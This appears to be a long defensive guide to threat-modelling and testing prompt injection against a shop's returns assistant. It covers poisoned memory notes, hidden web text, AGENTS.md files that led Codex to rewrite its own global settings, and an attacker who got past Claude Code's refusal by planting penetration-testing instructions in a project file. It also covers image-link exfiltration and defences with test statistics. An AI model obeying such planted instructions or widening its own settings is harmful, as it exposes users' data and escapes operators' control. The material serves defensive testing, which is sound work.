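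Customer-service software stores memories too, usually as a summary of each conversation. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in September 2026 that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had tested an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service. The team found that injected content could alter these summaries and carry an attacker's instructions into later sessions. The returns assistant's notes work in much the same way.

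Files and web pages can carry the planted text. In IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint describes a travel assistant that read a web page containing hidden text. A separate program extracted the hidden text along with the visible text, and the assistant saved a fake booking provider as a trusted fact. It later recommended that provider to the user. Forcepoint lists support tickets, email footers and PDFs with hidden text as other possible sources, and a returns assistant handles at least two of these.

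Loading each customer's notes only into that customer's conversations does not protect the shop from a dishonest customer, because that is the prompt he wants to change. Suppose he says in March that a manager has excused him from sending photos, and the model includes this in its summary. In April the statement is part of the system prompt, and the model has no sign that it came from the customer. A seller's doctored receipt could also put false information in an honest customer's prompt, and the assistant might then refuse that customer's valid claims for months.

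Memory can also cause a leak without an attacker. The 2026 study of OpenClaw-style agents includes 20 tasks in which someone asks the agent to read a configuration file and save the main points, and the agent saves the passwords too. In the shop, the equivalent would be a note containing a neighbour's address copied from a misdirected parcel.

The delay makes these attacks hard to catch. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Attacks that shifted the agent's behaviour gradually, or waited for a trigger, could pass checks that examined one step at a time. The simulations show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how common they are. The other memory attacks described here were also researchers' demonstrations.

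### Instruction files and tool descriptions

At least one attack through an instruction file has occurred outside a laboratory. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious software package. The instruction to install it came from a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Developers use files with that name to give coding agents instructions for a project. Codex follows such a file in any folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there, and a website can save a file to that folder without asking the user.

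Forever's researchers then reproduced the attack, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex ran it in more than 90% of attempts. Before installing anything, Codex changed its own settings for the whole computer, so that every later session, in any project, ran the attacker's command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was harder to fool, but in about half of the tests a different file led it to send its traffic, including the user's login token, through a server the researchers controlled.

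Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers start an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally. Forever sells protection against such attacks, and nobody knows who made the customer's file or how it got there, so this one incident is weak evidence of how often criminals use the method. OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to fix, because their agents are designed to follow the instruction file in the folder where they start.

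Users can exploit the same trust. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish report from July 2026 on research by the security company Check Point, describes an attacker who broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies with help from Claude Code. Claude refused at first. He then put instructions about penetration testing into the project's instruction file, which every later session loaded automatically, in effect giving his own words the operator's level of authority. Over 34 sessions, he wrote 1,088 commands, which led the agent to run 5,317.

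Many agents connect to outside tool servers through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server supplies a description of each tool, and the harness passes it to the model. Whoever runs the server can therefore change part of the hidden context without touching the operator's files, and a review at installation does not cover later versions of the description.

Check Point's evidence for this route is less direct than its evidence for instruction files. ETN reports a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a project file start a malicious MCP server without warning the user. The flaw concerned how a server gets connected, not what its descriptions contained. Check Point also found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined, but that figure covers security problems in general and doesn't show how many descriptions contain hostile instructions.

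The returns assistant reads no project files, but the shop's developers may use coding agents to maintain it. If an agent opens a poisoned file, it could edit the shop's rules in the code repository under the developer's name. The list of people and tools that can write to the system prompt should therefore include the developers' tools.

### The unauthorised edit to Grok

An insider can change a system prompt directly, without using a malicious image or file. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reported such a case in May 2025, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X, the social network. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then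 made claims about violence against white people in South Africa.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It was not the first incident. xAI had also blamed an episode in February on an unauthorised prompt change, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. The explanation for both rests on xAI's own account.

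If that account is right, the model did roughly what its prompt directed, so testing it with hostile images or messages would not have given any warning. Requiring review is also not enough if someone can skip it. A stronger control is for the software that deploys the prompt to reject any version without a second person's recorded approval.

xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. In July 2025 Grok caused another scandal with antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a particular sentence in the prompt. Willison found that the sentence did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended an automatic update with every deployment. The shop could make the same mistake with its approved copy, which is useful only if the engineers compare it with the prompt in real requests.

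### Routine updates by providers

Companies also change prompts for legitimate reasons. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the web, desktop and mobile apps for Claude start every conversation with a system prompt that Anthropic updates periodically. Anthropic has also used this prompt to supply the current date, so part of it can change daily without an edit. The company publishes one version for each current model, but other chats, including any with web search turned on, use unpublished versions.

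These updates do not apply to Anthropic's API, through which an application such as the shop's would call the model, so they would not affect the returns assistant. But an engineer can learn only a limited amount about the assistant by uploading a doctored receipt to the Claude website, where the model works under a different and partly unknown prompt.

An operator who builds on a provider's ready-made harness is more exposed to changes in the system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made Claude Code worse for some users. They also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. One change added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no problem and released it on 16 April. After users complained, engineers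 removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

Another change did not alter the system prompt, so an operator could not have found it by comparing prompts. Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once from a conversation that had been idle for an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. The model became forgetful, and the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

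All of these tests measured the quality of the work. Nobody reported whether the April line made the model easier or harder to attack, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that its wording is a poor guide to this. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every prompt change to Claude Code and releases riskier changes gradually. Operators who rely on someone else's harness can't do the same until they learn of each change.

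### A table in place of "fixed"

A table with one row for each part of the prompt should replace the statement "the system prompt is fixed." The table records who can write to each part, who reviews changes, and when the harness next reads that part. The shop's engineers fill it in from the printed prompt and the code that assembles the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Who can write to it | Who reviews a change | When the harness next reads it |
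|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's rules | Three developers and the coding agents they use | A second developer, by custom | At each deployment |
| Promotions file | Marketing staff, an outside agency and anyone with the shared link | Nobody | Every day at 5 a.m. |
| Notes from past conversations | The model, and through it the customer, sellers, couriers and anyone within earshot | Nobody | At the start of that customer's next conversation |
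| Customer's name and contact preferences | The customer and staff | Nobody | At the start of each conversation |
| Today's date | The server's clock | Nobody needs to | At every call |
| Descriptions of the look-up and refund tools | The shop's developers | A second developer, by custom | At each deployment |
| Description of the email tool | The company that supplies it | Nobody at the shop | Whenever the harness restarts |
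| Wording added by the software library that assembles the prompt | The library's maintainers | Nobody at the shop | At each library update |
| Text added by the model's provider | The provider | The provider | Unknown until the provider answers |

Because of the notes alone, two returning customers rarely get the same system prompt. A shop that serves 400 of them in a day sends about 400 different prompts, and the promotions file changes them all the next morning.

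The notes are the most urgent row because strangers can influence them, nobody reviews them, and the harness gives them the same authority as the shop's own rules. The engineers take them out of the system prompt. The harness now builds each note from the shop's database, with fixed fields for order number, date, claim and outcome, and passes it to the model as a tool result labelled untrusted. Staff can still read the model's free-text summaries, but the model no longer receives them.

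Fewer people can write to the promotions file, but a bad line in it reaches every customer. It might come from someone who stole the link, or from a colleague who writes "no questions asked" about a sale. The engineers restrict access to named staff and replace the file's prose with a form that has fields for product, discount, start date and end date. The harness rejects any other content and keeps using the previous day's version if a check fails.

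The time at which a change takes effect, shown in the last column, also determines how long a mistake lasts. Suppose someone adds a wrong discount at 2 p.m. on Monday. It takes effect at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, and staff notice and correct it at 9 a.m. Because the harness reads the file only once a day, the assistant keeps offering the discount until 5 a.m. on Wednesday, for 24 hours instead of four. The engineers therefore add a command that reloads the file immediately. The delay also gives a reviewer 15 hours to catch the Monday afternoon edit before it reaches customers.

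The harness hashes each part that should change only at a deployment, and does not start if a hash does not match an approved version. This makes the second developer's review a requirement rather than a custom, and would stop an edit like the one xAI reported unless the editor could also change the list of approved hashes. The engineers keep that list in a system that the people who write the prompt cannot write to. They also store an approved copy of the email tool's description and send the model that copy, so a change by the supplier takes effect only after a review.

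The new arrangement loses useful details that the old notes sometimes recorded and no database field covered, such as that a customer is hard of hearing and prefers email to phone calls. The engineers therefore add contact preferences to the customer's account page as tick-boxes, which the harness can copy into the prompt without copying anything a customer has typed.

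## Testing the threat model and acting on the results

The shop's threat model now lists adversaries, violating events, budgets and everyone who can write to the system prompt, but nobody has attacked the assistant yet. An engineer can turn an entry into a test once it specifies the event that counts as a violation, the channel the attacker uses, how many tries the attacker gets, and which system prompts the assistant runs with. The old entry, "users may send malicious images", specified only part of the channel and none of the rest.

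### One test for each line

| Adversary | Violating event | Channel | Budget | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who can change files on the courier's site | A customer's address reaches a stranger, or the shop pays a refund that nobody requested | Delivery photo, any pixel | 1,600 adaptive tries on each of 20 photos for each event | Current, sale-day and next release |
| Dishonest customer | The shop refunds goods that are not damaged | Uploaded photo, any pixel | 200 adaptive tries on each of 20 photos | The same three |
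| Maker of a receipt | The assistant refuses a valid refund | PDF page and text layer | 200 tries with a guessed request, then one try in each of 50 new conversations | Current |
| Person at the delivery address | The shop pays a refund that nobody requested | Printed notice, photographed at a real door | Two notices, no practice | Current |
| Person within earshot | The assistant acts on a request that the customer did not make | Voice message with a second speaker | 50 recordings, one try each | Current |
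| Insider or supplier | The harness starts with text that nobody approved | Prompt files and tool descriptions | One edit to each part | All versions |

The sale-day prompt contains a full promotions form, and the next-release prompt is the draft that the developers plan to deploy. The attacker runs a new search under each prompt. For the courier's photos, this takes 120 full searches (20 photos, two events and three prompts), which would cost up to $10,200 at the earlier estimate of $60–85 per search. The engineers halve the cost by searching all 20 photos under the current prompt and only five under each of the other two.

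Every test goes through the deployed harness, with tools that record refunds and emails without carrying them out. Sending the photos straight to the model would be quicker, but it could change the result tenfold because the shop's harness shrinks photos. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues halved the resolution of their doctored pictures and scaled them back up, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to 4%. Moving the text to another part of the picture cut the rate against Claude Opus 4.7 from 47% to as little as 1%, so a tester who tried only one position could easily miss the attack.

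Chen, Tsai and colleagues recommend an attacking model about as capable as the target, and they had to choose among models that did not refuse to write injections. If the shop's attacking model refuses, the test will show zero successes, so an engineer should also read a sample of its output.

Each trial starts a new conversation, because the harness would otherwise resend the previous photo. The engineers also write the scoring rule before the first run. Code can detect a refund or an email, but a person has to judge whether a reply contained a false promise, and people disagree. Schwarz had two reviewers label at least a fifth of the trials in each of his experiments, which is a reasonable amount for a shop to check.

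### Controls

A test that finds no violations may be broken. A harmless code in each picture confirms that the picture reached the model. The tester should also check that the assistant can perform the forbidden action when asked directly in the test environment. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of their injections worked on a set of office tasks, even with no defence in place. They confirmed that the injected text had reached the model, and that the model could carry out three of the six injected goals when asked directly. In those three cases, the model had apparently ignored the injected text. The results for the other three goals were uninformative, because the model could not have carried them out anyway.

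The testers use harmless media as the other kind of control. They pair each doctored photo with a copy that has the notice blanked out, and they also run several hundred ordinary files through the assistant, including photos of boxes covered in handling instructions, receipts with long terms and conditions, and voice messages with a radio playing. They then measure the share of honest customers whom the assistant refuses or misunderstands. Without this figure, the shop could adopt a defence that stops every attack by refusing nearly everything.

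### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the engineers put a different notice in each of 300 delivery photos and run each photo once. No customer's address reaches a stranger. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

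For 300 trials this gives 0.99%. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, which is easier to remember. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 trials would still find no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

| Independent trials, no successes | Upper bound on the true rate | Violations to allow for in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
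| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

So the shop cannot rule out ten leaked addresses per 1,000 delivery photos containing injections. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper bound would be about 1.6%.

The formula requires independent trials, which are easy to overcount. If the engineers had run ten photos 30 times each, they would have 300 results but perhaps only ten independent ones, since repeats of one photo tend to give the same result. The bound for ten trials is 26%. An attack test with 20 adaptive searches of 1,600 tries each involves 32,000 queries but only 20 trials. If all 20 searches fail, the attacker might still succeed on up to 14% of photos.

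The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. The 300 notices are a sample of what the engineers thought of writing, and an attacker can write others. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried plain instructions in 100 tool-call tasks against Claude Opus 4.7. All of them failed, which gives an upper bound of 3%, but an adaptive search succeeded on 47 of the same tasks. The 3% bound applies only to plain instructions, and 10,000 more failed attempts of that kind would have lowered it without making anyone safer. OpenAI similarly cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

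### Tests that are narrower than their threat models

A reviewer should compare what a threat model covers with what was tested, because the two often differ. Schwarz catalogues 41 risk patterns, some of which involve images and speech, but he tested only text and gave the models no tools. To test an instruction hidden in a picture, he gave the model the sentence that OCR software would probably have produced. He did not measure routes that need several components working together, and he labels them as unmeasured.

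His method fairly tests whether a model obeys text after a conversion. It cannot show whether the OCR software would have read that text, and it does not cover altered pixels. He also ran 50 or 100 trials per model, so even if a model never obeyed the text, its true rate of obeying could still be as high as 3–6%.

The shop could make the same mistake by typing the contents of a notice into the chat window and recording the result under "delivery photo".

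In other studies, the medium matches but the attacker is weaker than the one in the threat model. Narisetty and colleagues describe an adversary who knows the defence and keeps improving the attack against it, but they test only one hand-written template. They acknowledge this and propose testing a stronger, optimised attack next.

### Two defences built into the model

ARGUS, which Lu and colleagues published in December 2025, uses the finding that a model's activations differ when it obeys the user and when it obeys an injected instruction. It works in three stages during a single run of the model:

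1. In the early layers, a simple classifier decides whether the file contains an injected instruction. If not, the model continues normally.
2. In the middle layers, the software pushes the activations towards obeying the user. It uses a fixed push for the first token and only as much as necessary after that.
3. In the late layers, another classifier checks whether the answer still follows the injected instruction, and if so the software replaces the answer with a refusal.

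In Lu and colleagues' tests, the share of attacks in which the model followed the injected instruction fell from 25.1% to 0.1% for images, from 28.2% to 0.1% for video and from 12.6% to 0.0% for audio. The process added 3–6 milliseconds and did not change accuracy on clean files. These results are excellent, but the test was narrow, since every attack used the same style of opening and asked the model to print a random string.

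Hong and colleagues published ERASE, a method of training with partly blanked-out files, in October 2026. A frozen copy of the model receives the blanked-out file, while the copy in training receives the attacked file and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the trained copy's next-token probabilities towards the frozen copy's. Because the frozen copy can still use the rest of the file, the model learns to answer the user's question as well as to ignore the attacker. Once the model is in use, nobody has to find or blank out anything.

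Hong and colleagues ran both defences on the same attacked files. On the larger of their two models (7 billion parameters), ARGUS let the model follow the injected instruction, at least partly, in 0.1–0.6% of cases, and ERASE in none. They differed much more in how often the model answered the user's question correctly:

| Medium | Clean files, no defence | Attacked files, no defence | Attacked files, ARGUS | Attacked files, ERASE |
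|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 66.6% | 32.3% | 35.2% | 63.4% |
| Images | 59.3% | 46.6% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| Video | 38.3% | 27.4% | 36.9% | 39.4% |

Hong and colleagues then gave the smaller model ordinary tasks unrelated to injection. On a standard set of school maths problems, ARGUS's final check refused 82.9% of the answers in the version trained on images and 96.0% in the version trained on audio. Lu and colleagues had also used harmless controls, but these were clean files of the same kind as the attacked ones, so the problem did not appear. Hong and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used a different model, but the refusal rates are too high to dismiss for those reasons. The shop's controls should therefore come from its real traffic, including plain typed questions.

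ERASE kept its average accuracy on other tasks within one percentage point of the original model's. Hong and colleagues did not test it against adaptive attacks. It also assumes that the injected part occupies its own region of the file, so it may not work on an instruction that overlaps the crack in a lamp. SecOPD, a method designed for text, also blocked every attack in their tests and did slightly better on audio with the larger model.

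Because both defences require access to the model's internals, the shop can only ask its provider whether it does anything comparable.

### Seven defences an operator could add

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested simpler defences that any operator could try. They reran the images their search had produced for the tool-call tasks, with each defence in place. In the OCR defences, the model received the recognised text as well as the image.

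| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: use tools only when the user's message asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution and scale back up | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
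| The same, plus a warning about text found only in the picture | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All OCR text, between markers that call it untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence brought the rate near zero on all three models, and the best defence differed for each. The prompt about tools cut Gemini's rate from 85% to 18% but made no real difference to GPT-5.5's. If the shop chose a defence for one model and later switched to another, it could lose most of the protection without changing its own code.

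The figures are also optimistic, because the search optimised the pictures against undefended models. An attacker who knew about the markers would search for a picture that works despite them. The experiment measured attack success but not whether the models could still answer the questions, and halving the resolution of a receipt could easily make the small print unreadable.

### When a test fails

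Suppose the shop's 300 fixed notices all fail, but the adaptive searches succeed on three of the 20 delivery photos. In each case the reply contains an image link that sends the customer's address to an outside server, using the method Rehberger demonstrated in 2023.

Limiting what a deceived model can access is a better repair than telling it in the system prompt to ignore text in photos. Running the three photos again after adding that instruction would prove little, since the attacker can search for others that work. OWASP's August 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine, suggests cutting the number of tools, what each tool can do and its permissions.

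The engineers change permissions first. They make the chat window load pictures only from the shop's own server and move the delivery photo out of the main conversation. A separate call, with no tools and no customer data, receives the photo and must return one of three values: parcel visible, no parcel visible or unclear. The main model receives only that value. This is a simple form of a pattern Willison proposed, in which one model reads untrusted content and another holds the tools. A doctored photo can still produce the wrong value, but it can't make the call leak an address. The refund tool now takes the price from the order record, so a false amount on a receipt no longer affects the refund.

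The shop requires approval for actions that it cannot safely block outright. Before any refund, the customer has to press a button in the shop's own interface that shows the item and the amount. This stops refunds that nobody requested, but it does not stop a customer who is lying. Narisetty and colleagues warn that approval requests give the attacker a person to deceive and that people tire of them, so they recommend measuring how often a defence triggers these requests. One button per refund is probably tolerable, but a button for every order look-up would train customers to press without reading.

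Tracking untrusted data is the most ambitious option. CaMeL, a 2025 system, records where each value came from and who may read it, and ordinary code checks that record before a tool runs. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the designers found two ways to leak data past its checks.

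The shop needs only a small part of this. Its harness labels every value that came from a file, and no tool accepts a labelled value as an address, an amount or an order number without matching it to the database. A layer that checks only tool calls can miss a false claim in a photo, because the model can restate the claim in its own words, without a label.

None of these measures controls what the assistant tells people. If a receipt causes it to refuse a valid refund, the harm comes through an ordinary reply. The engineers therefore prevent the assistant from making final refusals. Every refusal includes a link to a staff member, who can see the order record and the original file.

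After a fix in code, an engineer no longer needs 300 trials to check whether the refund tool rejects $400. The engineer instead tries $100.01, a negative amount, two refunds of $60 on one order, and a refund in another currency. If the tool allows any of these, it has a bug. The adaptive searches then start again from scratch on the decisions the model still makes.

### What enforcement outside the model costs

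Narisetty and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Progent, the tool-call checker, reduced attack success on average, but both its protection and its usefulness varied widely. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks from each of three simulated applications, and ran everything three times.

| Application | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | With Progent | Tasks completed, undefended | With Progent |
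|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The agent lost about 40% of its usefulness on average. In the office tasks it lost half with no gain in security, since no attack had worked there even without the defence. The defended runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

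Much of this loss probably comes from how Progent gets its rules. A language model writes them for each task and can widen them after reading a tool's results. Here the same small model wrote them, whereas Progent's designers used GPT-4o. A rule that a person writes once, such as the $100 limit, needs no extra model calls and blocks few legitimate requests. The banking tests showed no loss of usefulness, which suggests that rules can be enforced with little loss when the permitted actions are clear.

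The adaptive attack targeted this rule-writing step by presenting the harmful action as routine and already approved, so that the model would add it to the permitted list. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, perhaps because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The rate is consistent with the 0.5–4.2% that Progent reports for its own adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security tools, and their results have not been peer reviewed, but they report the loss of usefulness as well as the protection.

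### What developers report

A shop choosing a model can consult its system card, where the developer publishes test results. In 2026 these cards differ so much that their numbers are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results by type of application and number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

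In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared what four developers had published on injection testing. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and included repeated attempts for several of these. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for connectors (links to outside services), based on known attacks. Meta reported results on one public set of 97 agent tasks, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.

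The next round of cards brought more numbers:

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks, per attempt | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Anthropic's card | Indirect injection, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |

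Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the passage from Anthropic's card that contains the 15-attempt figures. The browser result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 129 scenarios were independent samples of what a browser agent encounters, the upper bound would be 2.3%, which is a good result but does not show that the agent is immune.

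TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own figures and notes that they measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. OpenAI's indirect tests rank Sol as the least resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models, behind Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), while Anthropic's card ranks Sol as the most resistant. Both rankings can be right because the attacks and tasks differ, but a team that relied on one card would choose the wrong model according to the other.

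Results from one developer can also mean different things in different cards. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the limit. Anthropic built it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, which gives it some independence, although Anthropic still chose what to publish. OpenAI claims that the newer GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol, but the shop would need a rate, a number of attempts and a description of the attacks before it could use that claim.

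Published success rates for repeated attacks on GPT-5.5 alone include 11% in one text test, 21% on Anthropic's benchmark and 65% for a browsing agent. None of these tests measured attacks through a customer's photo in the shop's harness. The cards can help the shop shortlist models and decide what to ask providers, but the shop has to run its own tests to measure the success rate in its own system.

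### A checklist for a reviewer

A reviewer who did not write the threat model can ask for evidence on each of these points:

1. Take one saved request. Can the team name who could have written every piece of text and media in it?
2. Would two people reading the same log agree on whether each violating event occurred?
3. Does every adversary have a channel, a level of knowledge and a number of tries? If the model limits how much he may change a picture, is there a person who looks at that picture?
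4. Does the document say who can edit each part of the system prompt, and when an edit takes effect?
5. Which expensive mistakes can the model still make without any code stopping it?
6. Did testers send real pictures, recordings and PDFs through the deployed harness, under more than one system prompt?
7. Did the attacker know about the defences and adapt to them?
8. For every result of zero, how many independent trials were there, what is the upper bound, and did a control show that the attack could have worked?
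9. How many honest requests did the assistant refuse before and after each defence?
10. Which model, prompt and harness versions do the results apply to, and what change triggers a new test?
11. Who accepted the remaining risks, and on what date?

A missing answer to point 5 is the most serious, because the other gaps matter less if a deceived model can do little harm.

### The corrected threat model

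The version below replaces the shop's original one-sentence threat model. The test figures, like the shop, are invented.

- **Channels.** Typed messages, customers' photos, PDF receipts and voice messages reach the main model under the user role. Order records and case notes arrive as tool results labelled untrusted. The courier's delivery photos go to a separate call without tools or customer data, and only one of three fixed values comes back. The harness discards file names and camera data.
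- **Violations.** The shop pays a refund above $100 without a recorded approval, pays one that nobody requested, or pays for undamaged goods. Personal data reaches someone with no business with that order. The assistant refuses a valid refund or makes a promise that the returns policy doesn't support. The harness runs a prompt that nobody approved.
- **Adversaries, in order of priority.** A dishonest customer, whom the shop expects regularly. The maker of a receipt that an honest customer passes on. A person who can change files on the courier's site, who could reach hundreds of sessions. A person near the door or within earshot. An insider or supplier, rare but able to affect every customer.
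- **Knowledge and effort.** Every adversary may have read the system prompt. Nobody outside the developer has the model's weights. Tests allow 1,600 adaptive tries for a leaked address or an unrequested refund and 200 for other goals.
- **System prompt.** The prompt changes with each release and each day's promotions. Named staff can edit the promotions form, a second developer approves the rules, and the harness refuses to start if the approved parts differ from their recorded hashes. The model usually follows the prompt when a file contradicts it, and no costly rule depends on that.
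- **Limits in code.** The refund tool takes prices from the order record, requires a staff approval above $100, caps total refunds per customer and waits for the customer to press a button. The look-up tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders. The email tool fills in the customer's address. The chat window loads pictures only from the shop's server.
- **Test results.** Before the repairs, adaptive searches leaked an address through three of 20 delivery photos. Afterwards all 20 searches failed, which leaves an upper bound of 14% for photos like these. In 11 of 20 searches, a doctored photo persuaded the assistant that an undamaged lamp was broken. Receipts led it to refuse two of 50 valid refunds. Among 400 harmless conversations, it wrongly refused six requests.
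- **Accepted risks.** Some customers will obtain refunds of up to $100 with false photos. The shop limits this with the cap and staff checks on a sample, and the head of customer service reviews the losses each month. Some honest customers will get a wrong refusal and have to use the link to staff.
- **Not covered.** The contract with the model's developer deals with tampering during training. The shop has not tested altered recordings, because it transcribes voice messages. It does not accept video.
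- **Repeat the tests** when the model, the harness, an image library or the approved prompt changes, when the courier says who can replace its photos, and before sellers can join a conversation.
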